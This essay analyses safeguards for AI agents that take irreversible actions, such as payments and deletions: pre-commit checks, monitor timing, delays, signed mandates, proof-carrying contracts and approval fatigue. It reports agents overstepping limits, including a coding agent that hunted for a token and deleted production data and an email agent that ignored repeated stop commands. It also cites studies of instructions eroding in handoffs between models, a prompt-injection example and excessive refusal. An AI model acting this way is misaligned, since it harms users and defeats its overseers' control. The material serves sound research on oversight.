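A pre-commit check should therefore count a backup only if it would be available in the scenario it is meant to cover, much as Kurz and colleagues treat a recovery fund. One useful test is whether the credentials that delete the original could also delete the copy. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a fund with $124 billion in assets whose copies in different regions did not protect it when the cloud provider deleted its data. A backup with another company saved the data. Waghmare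 and Sufi's rules similarly let an agent treat an edit as restorable only after the system confirms that it has saved the earlier state. If the save fails, the edit goes back to its original class.

### Whether there is time to stop

Even a correctly sorted act raises a question of timing. Stopping it requires someone or something to detect the problem, notify whoever can respond, assess the situation and carry out the stop. The condition for success is:

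time to detect + time to notify + time to assess + time to stop ≤ time left before commitment

The window for preventing an irreversible act opens when evidence of the problem first exists. *MobileGrail* (2026), which trains safety monitors for AI agents that operate phones, illustrates this with an unauthorised transfer. At step 6 the agent selects a recipient whose number conflicts with the evidence, and at step 9 it presses "Confirm" and sends the money. A monitor has only those few steps to act. The end of the window is easier to identify than the beginning, since people can disagree about when the evidence became sufficient. *StepSafe* (2026) therefore scores monitors by when they intervene relative to the harmful step, and gives no credit for interventions that come too late to prevent it.

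Suppose the bank holds the 60-unit payment for 15 minutes before sending it, and evidence of a problem is available from the start. A monitor needs 4 minutes to detect the problem and 1 minute to alert an employee, who takes 6 minutes to assess it and 1 minute to cancel the payment. The total is 12 minutes, so the bank stops the payment with 3 minutes to spare. If the employee is busy with another case for 5 minutes, the total rises to 17, and by then the bank has sent the money and cannot get it back.

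The bank could instead let the alarm freeze the payment automatically and do the assessment afterwards. Detection and the freeze would then use only 4 minutes and perhaps a few seconds of the 15 minutes available. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which describes a similar sequence for much larger dangers, notes that automated limits can act on warning signals before people understand the underlying problem. However, false alarms will also freeze legitimate payments.

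*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written by two Federal Reserve economists in a personal capacity, gives the most detailed treatment of this race. In its example, a trading agent's borrowing drifts towards a limit that it will reach in 20 seconds. A monitor takes a noisy reading every 0.1 seconds and needs about 35 readings, or 3.5 seconds, to detect a problem with confidence. The response takes another 0.05 seconds, so it is complete well before the borrowing reaches the limit. With one reading every 30 seconds, the same monitor would need more than 17 minutes. Better analysis of each reading would help a little, but the readings would still be too infrequent.

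The condition is a minimum, because real delays and drifts vary. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, if the total delay equals the expected time to the limit, the agent still crosses the limit at least half the time. An institution should compare its slow responses, such as those on a Sunday night, with the fastest failures it expects.

### When monitoring makes no difference

At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, and Crane needed up to ten minutes to alert Railway. Nagaraj and Lee consider the extreme case, in which commitment takes no time at all. They assume that irreversible failures occur at random at a constant average rate, written Λ, which depends only on what the agent is able to do. Monitoring and intervention do not affect the rate. The probability of at least one such failure in a period of length T is then

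1 − exp(−ΛT)

The formula follows from dividing the period into n short intervals. The chance of getting through one interval without a failure is about 1 − ΛT/n. The chance of getting through the whole period is the product of these n chances, which approaches exp(−ΛT) as the intervals get shorter.

Take a rate of 0.001 per day, or one failure every 1,000 days on average. Over a year, ΛT is 0.365 and the probability of at least one failure is about 31%. Halving the rate lowers it to about 17%. Doubling the number of monitors, or making them faster, leaves it at 31%. For a bank running ten such agents that fail independently, the probability of at least one failure in the year is about 97%. (A common shock, one fault that strikes many agents at once, would instead make failures rarer but simultaneous.)

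Only a change in what the agent can do affects these numbers. Nagaraj and Lee point to trading firms, which set a hard limit at the point where orders leave the firm because nobody can undo a completed trade. They argue that, for the same reason, firms take away a coding agent's access to live systems instead of just monitoring how it uses that access.

The rates are only illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee call calibration the central open problem, and no bank has a reliable figure for how often its payment agent will make an irreversible mistake. The formula also covers only whether a failure happens, not how much it costs.

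### Testing the assumption

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption. If monitoring cannot affect the rate, it cannot affect a probability that depends only on the rate and the length of time. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this and defend the assumption. In their simulations, the probability stayed the same whatever the monitors did, but this result was guaranteed because the simulations drew the failure times independently of the monitors.

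The assumption does not cover the pre-commit check. It would be badly wrong if it did, since a check is meant to stop some acts from happening. In this model, a hard limit that every order must pass and a compulsory confirmation step both count as prevention, because they change what the agent can do. An approval that the bank requires only after a monitor raises an alarm counts as monitoring. The result therefore limits what an institution can expect from watching its agents and repairing the damage later, which is a reason to use the check. If a check stopped nine in ten of the failures in the example, the rate of residual failures would be 0.0001 per day, and the yearly probability would fall to about 3.6%.

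A better objection to Nagaraj and Lee's assumption is that a monitor may see the preparation for an irreversible act. They defend the assumption by noting that a monitor learns of an instantaneous commitment only when it happens. In the *MobileGrail* example, the final tap is practically instantaneous, but the evidence appears three steps earlier. At PocketOS, the agent's search for a token in an unrelated file was a warning sign, but nothing was watching for it. If 60% of the bank's irreversible failures gave enough warning for a monitor to stop the agent, the rate would fall from 0.001 to 0.0004 per day, and the yearly probability from 31% to about 14%, without any change in what the agent is allowed to do.

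The model assumes that intervention affects neither the rate nor the hidden condition that makes an agent misbehave, but in practice a bank can shut down an agent it suspects. Nagaraj and Lee write of a closely related theorem that its assumption "encodes a substantive claim about what review can and cannot do". The result therefore applies best to failures that come without useful warning, such as a single wrong call in the middle of ordinary work. An institution that wants credit for its monitoring should be able to show how often warnings appear and how long before commitment they come.

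### Buying time with a delay

An institution can also make commitment take longer. Nagaraj and Lee list settlement delays, confirmation steps and staged commitments, and class them as prevention because someone has to build them into the action beforehand. Once the delay exceeds the time needed to detect a problem and respond, the act becomes effectively reversible and monitoring becomes useful again.

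After the PocketOS deletion, Railway added a 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, the same delay it already applied to deletions made through the dashboard. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so the delay would have left him almost two days to spare. Abdelwahab describes the general approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

With an instant payment, any delay has to come before the bank sends the instruction, since nobody can recall the money afterwards. The bank could book the payment, reserve the funds and wait 15 minutes before sending it. It could also split a payment of 60 units, sending 5 first and the rest once the customer confirms that the right person received them, which limits the irreversible loss from a mistake to 5. A publication could similarly go to a few colleagues before it goes to the public. None of this works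 if the agent can waive or bypass the delay, or if nobody checks the payment during it.

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, cites two classic works on the value of waiting. Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping other choices open has a value of its own, because new information may arrive. Dixit and Pindyck later compared an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option, since it uses up the chance to decide later. Li concludes that a system that simply maximises expected value will tend to commit too early. That applies to a system that ignores the option of waiting, but a system that considers it can weigh it against the disadvantages of delay.

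That cost can be large. Suppose the bank's agents make 1,000 payments of 60 units each day, one payment in 2,000 is wrong, and an hour's hold would let staff catch half the errors. The expected loss is 30 units a day, and the hold would save 15, or 0.015 units per payment. The hold is worthwhile only if an hour's wait costs the average customer less than 0.015 units. Now suppose the bank can identify the 50 payments a day that contain 80% of the errors. Holding only those would save 12 units a day, or 0.24 per held payment, so the bank could justify a wait that costs each affected customer 16 times as much.

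An average also obscures the irreversible harm that delay does to some customers, such as a buyer whose money must arrive by noon. Some acts need to be fast because they protect people. A bank should block a stolen card immediately, and a person who asks a company to delete leaked private data doesn't want the company to keep it for another 48 hours.

Confirmation steps take people's time and attention. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 770 recorded runs in which an agent had completed a harmless task. Their main rule would have interrupted 651 of them at least once. A simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have interrupted 652, so almost all of the burden came from asking before acts that change something. An institution may prefer to forbid the agent from attempting some acts at all.

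### The Systemic Irreversibility Baseline

The classes discussed so far help an institution sort its agents' actions. In *Beyond Remediation*, Duseja (2026) proposes a rule for regulators to sort kinds of harm, called the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline. Under this rule, a harm is effectively irreversible when nobody can restore things to "functional equivalence" within a time relevant to governance. To count as systemic, the harm must also damage trust or standing across many relationships and spread faster than anyone can correct it.

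The sorting then determines the response:

- Harms that people can repair stay under ordinary remedies.
- Irreversible but local harms fall under strict liability.
- Systemic irreversible harms call for precautions in the design of the technology, including traceable human oversight, thresholds for uncertainty, deliberate friction for users and records of where content came from.
- Job losses from automation that works as intended go to economic policy.

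The last category is a sensible addition, since checking an agent's acts one at a time would do nothing about unemployment. The baseline also accounts for harms that require precautions because no later remedy will be adequate.

As a rule for deciding what an agent may do, however, the baseline would misclassify many acts. The bank's mistaken payment is irreversible but local, so the baseline would apply strict liability. It would do the same for the permanent loss of one hospital's records, if the harm stayed within that hospital. Strict liability gives the hospital or its supplier a reason to take precautions but doesn't require any, and compensation can't restore a patient's history. Precautions against local harms are often easy to take, as Railway's 48-hour delay suggests. Requiring prevention only for harms that spread would exclude many of the cases in which prevention works best.

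Whether an act counts as undone also depends on the deadline. A regulator working over months would probably count the PocketOS data as restored, but the rental companies needed it by Saturday morning. It may also be impossible to know in advance whether a harm will spread. When an agent publishes a leaked document, the same act may reach no readers or a million, depending on who finds the document first. The baseline was designed for broad categories such as synthetic misinformation and AI-generated defamation, where experience can show how harms usually spread. Waghmare and Sufi's default is safer for a single act about to take effect, because the software treats any call it doesn't recognise as irreversible until someone has established otherwise.

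## Finding what the check takes on trust

The bank puts the 60-unit payment through the full check because the payment is irreversible. Even if the check works perfectly, it can still release a harmful payment. A record may be false, the mandate may have been bad from the start or changed before it reached the agent, and the facts may change before the payment has served its purpose.

### A false premise with valid evidence

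Suppose the bank accepts a new account number only if the supplier confirms it from its registered email address. A criminal breaks into the supplier's mailbox, sends an invoice with a different account number and confirms it. The email comes from the right address, is recent and refers to a real order, so the payment meets the condition on premises and the money goes to the criminal. An approver reading the same file would probably let the payment through too.

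*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) distinguishes between whether a report was made and whether it is correct. A record that a service reported a certain price at ten o'clock remains true whatever the price is now, but it doesn't establish that the price is right. Similarly, the bank can verify that it received a confirmation, but it needs to know where the supplier wants the money.

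Moonwell, a platform that lends against cryptocurrency, lost money in early 2026 because it relied on a false price. It gets prices and other outside facts from a feed called an "oracle". According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the platform showed a token called cbETH at just over a dollar when the market price was around $2,200. Bots and people rushed to exploit the error, liquidations spread across the platform, and Moonwell ended up with $1.78 million in bad debt. At the false price, loans secured on cbETH appeared to have almost no collateral behind them, so a rule that allows the liquidation of unsafe loans would have applied.

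### A mandate that changed on its way to the agent

In the earlier example, a customer-first rule turned into a bank-first rule before it reached the agent. Kurz and colleagues tested when such a reversal matters. They used a program in place of the agent, which could handle a request directly, run a fast check, ask for clarification or refer the request to a specialist. Varying the evidence, the deadline, the priority and the available routes produced 576 labelled contexts, but many repeated the same choice under different labels, so only 32 combinations were distinct. Reversing the priority changed the route in 4 of the 32, which account for 96 of the 576 contexts. In every context, the program followed the rule it had received.

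The other 28 combinations came out the same because a priority matters only when there is a choice. That requires a payment with an unresolved question, a deadline that leaves time for a slower route, and at least two open routes. These cases are constructed, so 4 in 32 is not an estimate for real banks, but it suggests that a reversed priority could go unnoticed through many routine payments.

The reversal also broke none of the mandate's binding limits. Dropping the limit on delay from the transmitted mandate instead led the program to break the original limit in 120 contexts. Dropping the requirement for verified evidence before direct handling led it to break that requirement in 192. A check against the original mandate's limits could catch these breaches but not the reversed priority, because both routes are within the limits.

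Language models can weaken instructions when they summarise work for each other. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one model reviewed a request and identified a missing approval that should block it. Another model wrote a handoff, and a third chose an action from the handoff without seeing the full policy. The reviewer was right in all 1,296 runs. When the handoff carried the original restriction unchanged, the third model never chose a forbidden action. After several simulated rounds of compression, the restriction lost its force in 97.2% of handoffs, and the model chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of runs. When handoffs left the missing approval for the next agent to sort out, the restriction lost its force less often (76.7%), but the model chose a forbidden action more often (60.8%). In one example, the handoff still mentioned the approval but called it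 a formality.

These tasks were synthetic, and the researchers chose kinds of handoff that would stress-test restrictions. They also told the third model to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats, which probably raised the rates.

Something similar has happened in ordinary use. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected the agent OpenClaw to her email and asked it to suggest what to delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation to save space, and the agent lost the instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that the agent tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop, and that Yue had to terminate it from the computer it was running on.

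A pre-commit check can avoid relying on the agent's summary. Sun and colleagues replayed 64 weakened handoffs, which led to forbidden actions in 85.2% of runs. The rate fell to zero when they restored the full restriction. It also fell to zero when they left the handoffs weakened but gave the third model the result of a simulated permission lookup. This supports checking permissions at their source, provided the source is correct.

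A digital signature can protect the mandate from changes. In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) proposes software that compares every tool call with a mandate signed by the person or organisation granting the authority. An agent can delegate only the same or narrower authority to another agent, and cannot remove a requirement for confirmation. The system is still under construction, and the paper reports no test results. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds broad agreement among a few early proposals that authority should narrow at each step and stay linked to the original task, but doesn't present the matter as settled.

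A signature guarantees only that the wording hasn't changed since someone signed it. If the bank's board decided to put customers first but the employee drafting the mandate wrote the reverse, the mistaken mandate would still pass the signature check.

### A bad rule, followed exactly

Suppose the mandate tells the agent to release any payment that the customer has confirmed twice. A fraudster posing as a police officer persuades a customer to move 60 units to a "safe account". The customer confirms twice, and the account belongs to the person named on the payment. The evidence is accurate and the mandate arrived intact, but the rule doesn't protect a customer whom a fraudster is coaching.

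Racioppi writes that a mandate's constraints limit "authority, not judgment", and that a permitted call can still be a bad idea. Kurz and colleagues can test whether the agent followed the authorised mandate, but they take the mandate as given. A reviewer with complete records would find nothing wrong with the agent's conduct here and would have to ask who wrote the rule and why.

Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. The agent can satisfy every clause and still produce a useless trip. They suggest using other AI agents to search for such outcomes and show them to the parties before signing. This could expose many bad rules, but only if the parties recognise the outcomes as bad. They also warn that an agent optimising within the clauses will push towards outcomes that satisfy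 the clauses but not the parties' intention.

### Changes between the check and the effect

The bank runs its check when it books the payment, and the facts can change during the 15-minute hold before the money leaves. The bank might withdraw the mandate in that time, or discover that a criminal has taken over the payee's account. Kurz and colleagues require the bank's policy to state whether a waiting payment needs a fresh check of authority before the bank sends it. A fresh check would considerably shorten the time between the last check and the payment.

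Delivery can also leave the bank unsure whether the payment took effect. If an acknowledgement goes missing and the bank sends the money again, it may pay twice. If it assumes the payment failed and frees the reserved funds, it may leave a real loss uncovered. Kurz and colleagues therefore require the bank to keep the reservation until it has established what happened.

No fresh check can deal with events after the money arrives. The 60 units might pay for a machine from a supplier that goes bankrupt before delivering it, even if every fact the bank relied on was correct when the payment became final.

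### What the tests left outside

Kurz and colleagues list what their tests covered and what they left as assumptions. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Part of the arrangement | What they tested | What they left outside | How the payment could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Choice of route; errors in transmission | Whether the mandate is adequate and its preferences well chosen | The rule accepts a coached customer's confirmation |
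| Authority and evidence | Withdrawals, expiry and completion of evidence | Proof of identity; validity of outside sources | A criminal controls the supplier's mailbox |
| Human control | Approval tied to the current version; stated time limits | Authenticity of approval tokens; staff performance | Someone forges the approval |
| Money | Booking payments; matching funds to losses | Accuracy of loss estimates; whether recovery works in law | The loss is 9 units, and the bank estimated 6 |
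| Records | Recovery of five facts from stored records | Lasting capture, custody and interpretation | A reviewer misreads which rule applied |
| Held and uncertain payments | Nothing; requirements only | Staff workflow; enforcement across several systems; reconciliation | Two offices each think the other is handling the case |

These limits are reasonable for a study of how a check works, but a bank that adopts the check needs its own evidence for each item in the third column.

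### Why more conditions don't finish the job

The bank can answer each failure with another condition. It could phone the supplier before accepting a new account number, which would defeat the criminal with the stolen mailbox. But the phone number comes from a directory that someone may have altered. Protecting the directory requires a rule about who may edit it and evidence that the editors are who they appear to be. Each condition makes fraud harder, and many are worth adding, but the bank eventually has to rely on something it hasn't checked.

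Other failures come from events that nobody thought to write a condition for. Contracts have the same problem. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) observe that it may be extremely costly to specify what everyone must do in every possible situation. They divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. In their example, a publisher pays a printer for a certain number of copies of a book and later wants another print run. The contract doesn't mention one, so the owner of the printing press decides whether to do it.

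*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) describes a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for its coal. The plant needs pure coal, but there are too many possible impurities for the contract to cover them all. Ten years later, the impurity that matters is ash. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to supply it.

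A mandate for an AI agent is incomplete in the same way. Suppose the supplier announces that it is merging with another company and asks customers to delay their payments. The mandate doesn't mention mergers and all nine conditions hold, so the bank's software sends the 60 units. Nobody at the bank decided that this was the right response to a merger. The software paid by default because the bank hadn't given the decision to anyone else.

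Grossman and Hart argue that when a contract leaves a choice open, some explicit or implicit default must allow one party to make it. For the bank, a sensible default is to give a named employee the power to stop any payment for reasons the mandate doesn't list. The bank should also agree with its software supplier on who makes the choices their contract leaves open. If the contract doesn't specify who decides when to replace the agent's model, the supplier that owns the software may decide alone.

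The theory carries over imperfectly. Grossman and Hart assume that the parties can renegotiate at no cost once they can see what the contract left out, but renegotiation doesn't help with money that has already gone. The employee has to act before the money is committed, which requires someone to notice that the case is unusual.

Economists have also challenged the need for residual rights. As Hart recounts, Maskin and Tirole showed in 1999 that a contract could work without them. The mine's manager would announce the cost of supplying the coal, the power plant could challenge the figure, and a test with large fines would make honesty the manager's best choice. Hart replies that he knows of no real contract that works this way, and concludes that people are not rational enough to write one. The payment case has a simpler obstacle, because the mechanism draws out only facts that both parties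 know but can't prove to a court, and neither the bank nor the real supplier knows about the criminal in the mailbox.

### Blocking whenever there is doubt

Instead of listing every danger, a bank could adopt a broad rule of blocking any payment it is unsure about. Racioppi's software applies such a rule to authority. It refuses if a mandate is missing, a tool is unknown or it can't verify a signature. A broad rule can cover events that nobody foresaw, because the bank's doubt triggers it, whatever the cause. It would help with the merger if someone connected the announcement to the payment. It could also have helped Moonwell, since a price of about a dollar for a token worth $2,200 is an obvious reason for doubt.

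But the rule does nothing when the bank is confident but wrong. The criminal's email matched the supplier's records and the coached customer confirmed twice, so neither would have raised doubt under the bank's own tests.

Blocking also harms people whose payments were fine. Suppose the bank is unsure about 100 payments of 60 units, and 5 of them are wrong. Sending them all would lose 300 units. Blocking them all would save the 300 but stop 95 good payments. If each of those 95 customers then owes 0.6 units in late fees, the total is 57 units, so blocking is better. Now suppose all 100 customers are buying houses and will each lose a deposit of 15 units if the money doesn't arrive by noon. Blocking would then cost the 95 customers 1,425 units, almost five times what it saves. They would also lose the houses, which may be as irreversible as a payment to the wrong account.

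More generally, let *p* be the chance that a payment is wrong, *L* the loss from sending a wrong one and *D* the loss from blocking a good one. If blocking a wrong payment costs nothing, the bank should block when

*p* > *D* / (*L* + *D*)

With *L* at 60, the threshold is about 1% for the late fee and 20% for the lost deposit. At a 5% chance of error, the bank should block the first kind of payment and send the second.

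Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose that the confidence an agent needs before acting should rise with the severity of the act. This is sensible but incomplete. The payments in both groups are equally severe, so the rule would require the same confidence for each. It should also account for the severity of refusing. They do recognise excessive caution as a failure, which they call "overclosure", and suggest measuring how often an agent escalates tasks it had authority to complete.

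When there is time, the bank can often do better by asking for more evidence. A house buyer at ten to twelve may not have time. The bank could make exceptions for urgent payments, but it would have to know which ones are really urgent. Fraudsters often claim urgency, so the exception would depend on a claim they have good reason to fake.

The recovery condition in the contract of Kurz and colleagues also leaves out refusals. When the bank blocks a payment, it reserves no funds for a buyer who loses a deposit as a result. Where refusal can cause irreversible harm, the bank should plan for that loss as well.

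### Delegation envelopes and proof-carrying contracts

Two proposals from 2026 try to state more precisely what an agent may do without asking. Armesto and Kolb define a "delegation envelope" as the set of acts an institution has authorised in advance. An act is inside the envelope if it fits the task, rests on admissible evidence, uses a permitted method and falls within the agent's authority. The agent may act inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. In their travel example, an agent may hold, but not buy, a new fare on a domestic flight in the same cabin if the price difference is at most 200, using airline data less than 15 minutes old.

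Two properties follow from the definition. First, if the institution tightens the four conditions for a fixed set of possible acts, the envelope cannot grow. Second, a series of permitted steps needs its own test, as with the confidential file and the web request. An institution might allow an employee to draft payment instructions and to approve payments, but forbid the same employee from doing both for one payment.

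These results are useful for organising a mandate, but they don't establish that an agent will stay inside the envelope or that the envelope is in the right place. Armesto and Kolb use "authorized" to mean permitted by the institution's policy, which may be harmful or incomplete. They acknowledge that their method moves ambiguity into documents people can inspect rather than removing it. The paper reports no experiments.

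Proof-carrying contracts offer a stronger guarantee. Ciliberto and colleagues require an agent to submit a mathematical proof with each tool call, showing that the call keeps the contract's clauses true for any behaviour the tool's description allows. A program called the Airlock checks the proof before running the call. The agent may find it difficult to produce a proof, but checking one is comparatively easy and doesn't require anyone to trust the agent's reasoning.

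For the bank, a clause might require total payments, including fees, to stay within 100 units. The agent could choose the order and size of the payments, but would have to prove for each one that the total couldn't exceed 100. In the paper's travel example, a contract allows an agent to send a passport only to the consulate. A malicious email contains a request to send it to another address. The agent can't prove that doing so complies with the contract, so the Airlock blocks it.

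Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold in the system's records at every instant, for any agent, even a malicious one. They checked proofs in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. They assume that the proof checker is sound, that the tools do nothing outside their descriptions, that the contract starts in a valid state and stays valid between calls, and that the Airlock runs as specified. To cover every agent, they also assume that the agent can act only through the Airlock.

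Two further assumptions connect the records to the world. The paper calls them fidelity, meaning that the records continue to describe the world correctly, and adequacy, meaning that keeping the clauses gives the parties the protection they want. The coached customer's payment fails on adequacy. The stolen mailbox could fail on either. If the record means "this is the supplier's account", it is false and fidelity fails. If it means only "the supplier's address sent a confirmation", it is true, but the clause that relies on it is too weak, so adequacy fails.

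The parties can sometimes prove adequacy. If the records never understate spending, and a clause keeps recorded spending within the budget, then real spending is within the budget too. But they can't prove in the same way that a budget was the right protection to ask for. They can also make mistakes when they translate their intentions into formal clauses.

Proof-carrying contracts can also produce wrongful refusals. The agent may fail to find the proof for a safe payment in time, or the tool's description may allow for a danger that could never happen. The paper leaves measuring these drawbacks to future work.

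Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording whether the parties will prove each remaining assumption from other premises, make someone responsible for it, reduce the risk, or accept it. The bank could make its payment provider responsible for enforcing charge limits, test the evidence about payees, and accept that its mandate may omit some kinds of fraud. An agreement to take responsibility for a failed assumption helps settle who bears the loss, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

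## Judging whether human approval carries real responsibility

The bank's check also depends on trusting the human approver. It can confirm that the 60-unit payment has a current approval token, but not that the approver read the file, understood it or felt free to refuse. If the payment goes wrong, though, the approver's name will be in the record, and people will be inclined to blame that person.

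### What an approval needs behind it

Matthias's principle that people are responsible only for what they control applies to approvers as well as manufacturers. To have real control over a payment, an approver needs information, time, competence, the authority to refuse, and assurance that refusing won't be held against them.

The information given to the approver has to cover what the act will do, including any facts that count against it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases the approval prompt showed a command but not its effects. One prompt asked users to approve running a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80 cases users had allowed the agent to act without asking, often because it would otherwise have prompted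 them hundreds of times per session.

The time allowed for review has to suit the case, and the reviewer has to be competent to make that particular decision. An employee who is good at spotting forged invoices may not know whether a database change is safe.

An approver's authority to refuse means little if a manager routinely releases the payments they stop. Approvers can also be penalized indirectly for refusing, for example if the bank ranks them by how many payments they clear per hour. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes how social workers who use predictive algorithms can be blamed for ignoring the data if they override the algorithm and a tragedy follows, or for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

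An approval can be formally valid without any of this. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* cites reports that physicians at the US health insurer Cigna denied claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A physician had signed off on every denial, but nobody can assess a patient's claim in 1.2 seconds.

In *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) describes a recruiter who reviews an AI system's ranking of job applicants and can override it at any point. The system ranks people by how closely they match the firm's past "high performers", and the recruiter never asks whether that is a good definition of merit. Walton argues that the firm can attribute the decision to her, but that she hasn't exercised the judgment that would make her properly answerable for it. A bank can't reasonably expect every payment approver to reconsider its whole policy, but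 it can have one person set the rule and another apply it, as long as somebody thought about the rule and the records show who.

### Seventy-two seconds per request

Suppose the approver receives 400 requests in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the approver will see, on average, two harmful requests and 1,998 harmless ones every five days. An approver who catches half the harmful ones will let about one through in that time.

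People are bad at spotting rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images, and they missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. Harmful requests in the bank's example are a hundred times rarer than the cancerous images were at 10%.

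People who see many permission prompts tend to stop paying attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

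At a catch rate of 13.6%, the bank's approver would let a harmful request through about every three days. But that rate comes from the vendor's own study, published to support its decision to replace most prompts with the automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic's data from real use suggest that people don't approve everything automatically. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, perhaps because a plan gives them something to disagree with.

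### How well people catch errors

Results vary a lot with the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, spending about eight seconds on each decision. They did much better than the coding testers, but the descriptions were in plain language and unrequested actions were common. Some of the unrequested actions were also fairly harmless. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while twelve let it read private messages.

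People given more time may still check the wrong things. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. In 71 cases the faulty code passed the supplied tests. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of these cases. They did some extra checking in 65, but much of it was generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the fault, but in five of those they didn't recognise the fault.

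In 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so low confidence rarely warned of a remaining fault. An approver's sincere statement that a payment looked fine is therefore weak evidence that they examined it properly.

Being willing to disagree with the AI isn't enough either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. The professionals followed 55% of the recommendations whether or not they were biased, so their rejections didn't single out the biased ones. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination.

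Doctors make similar mistakes. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose version contained planted errors scored significantly lower, although all 44 had completed 20 hours of AI training. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

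These findings fit a long history of research on automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

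Other studies find much smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) collected 560 AI-assisted assessments from pathology experts, who abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of them, about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the predicted rate of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 18.2% for the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weak or absent when experts did realistic versions of their own work, and suggested that many other participants had no incentive to review the advice properly.

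A bank therefore shouldn't assume that its approvers will catch harmful requests at the rate found in any of these experiments. It could measure its own rate by planting harmful requests in the queue and automatically blocking any that an approver lets through.

### Sending the approver fewer requests

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft argued in a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Suppose the bank's software selects 40 of the 400 daily requests, giving the approver 12 minutes for each. If those 40 include 80% of the harmful requests, and the approver catches 80% of those, the bank stops 64% of all harmful requests instead of 50%. A harmful request then gets through about every seven days instead of every five.

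A fifth of the harmful requests never reach the approver, which limits the improvement from the extra time. Even with a perfect approver, one would get through every 12 or 13 days. If the software found only 60% of the harmful requests, the bank would stop 48% of them, slightly fewer than when the approver saw everything. The requests that the software misses are also likely to look routine, such as an invoice from a supplier whose mailbox a criminal controls.

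Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges the first 50 requests perfectly and then becomes less reliable. When all 125 test actions went to the reviewer, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when only 72% of the actions went to the reviewer. The simulation shows how asking for more approvals can make a system less safe, but Turan assumed the rate at which the reviewer tires, so the results don't show at what point this would happen with real people.

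One version of Yan's experiment provides a check on this idea. An AI model reviewed the 18 actions and passed only 10 to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than those who reviewed all 18. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, in which case showing fewer could not reduce fatigue.

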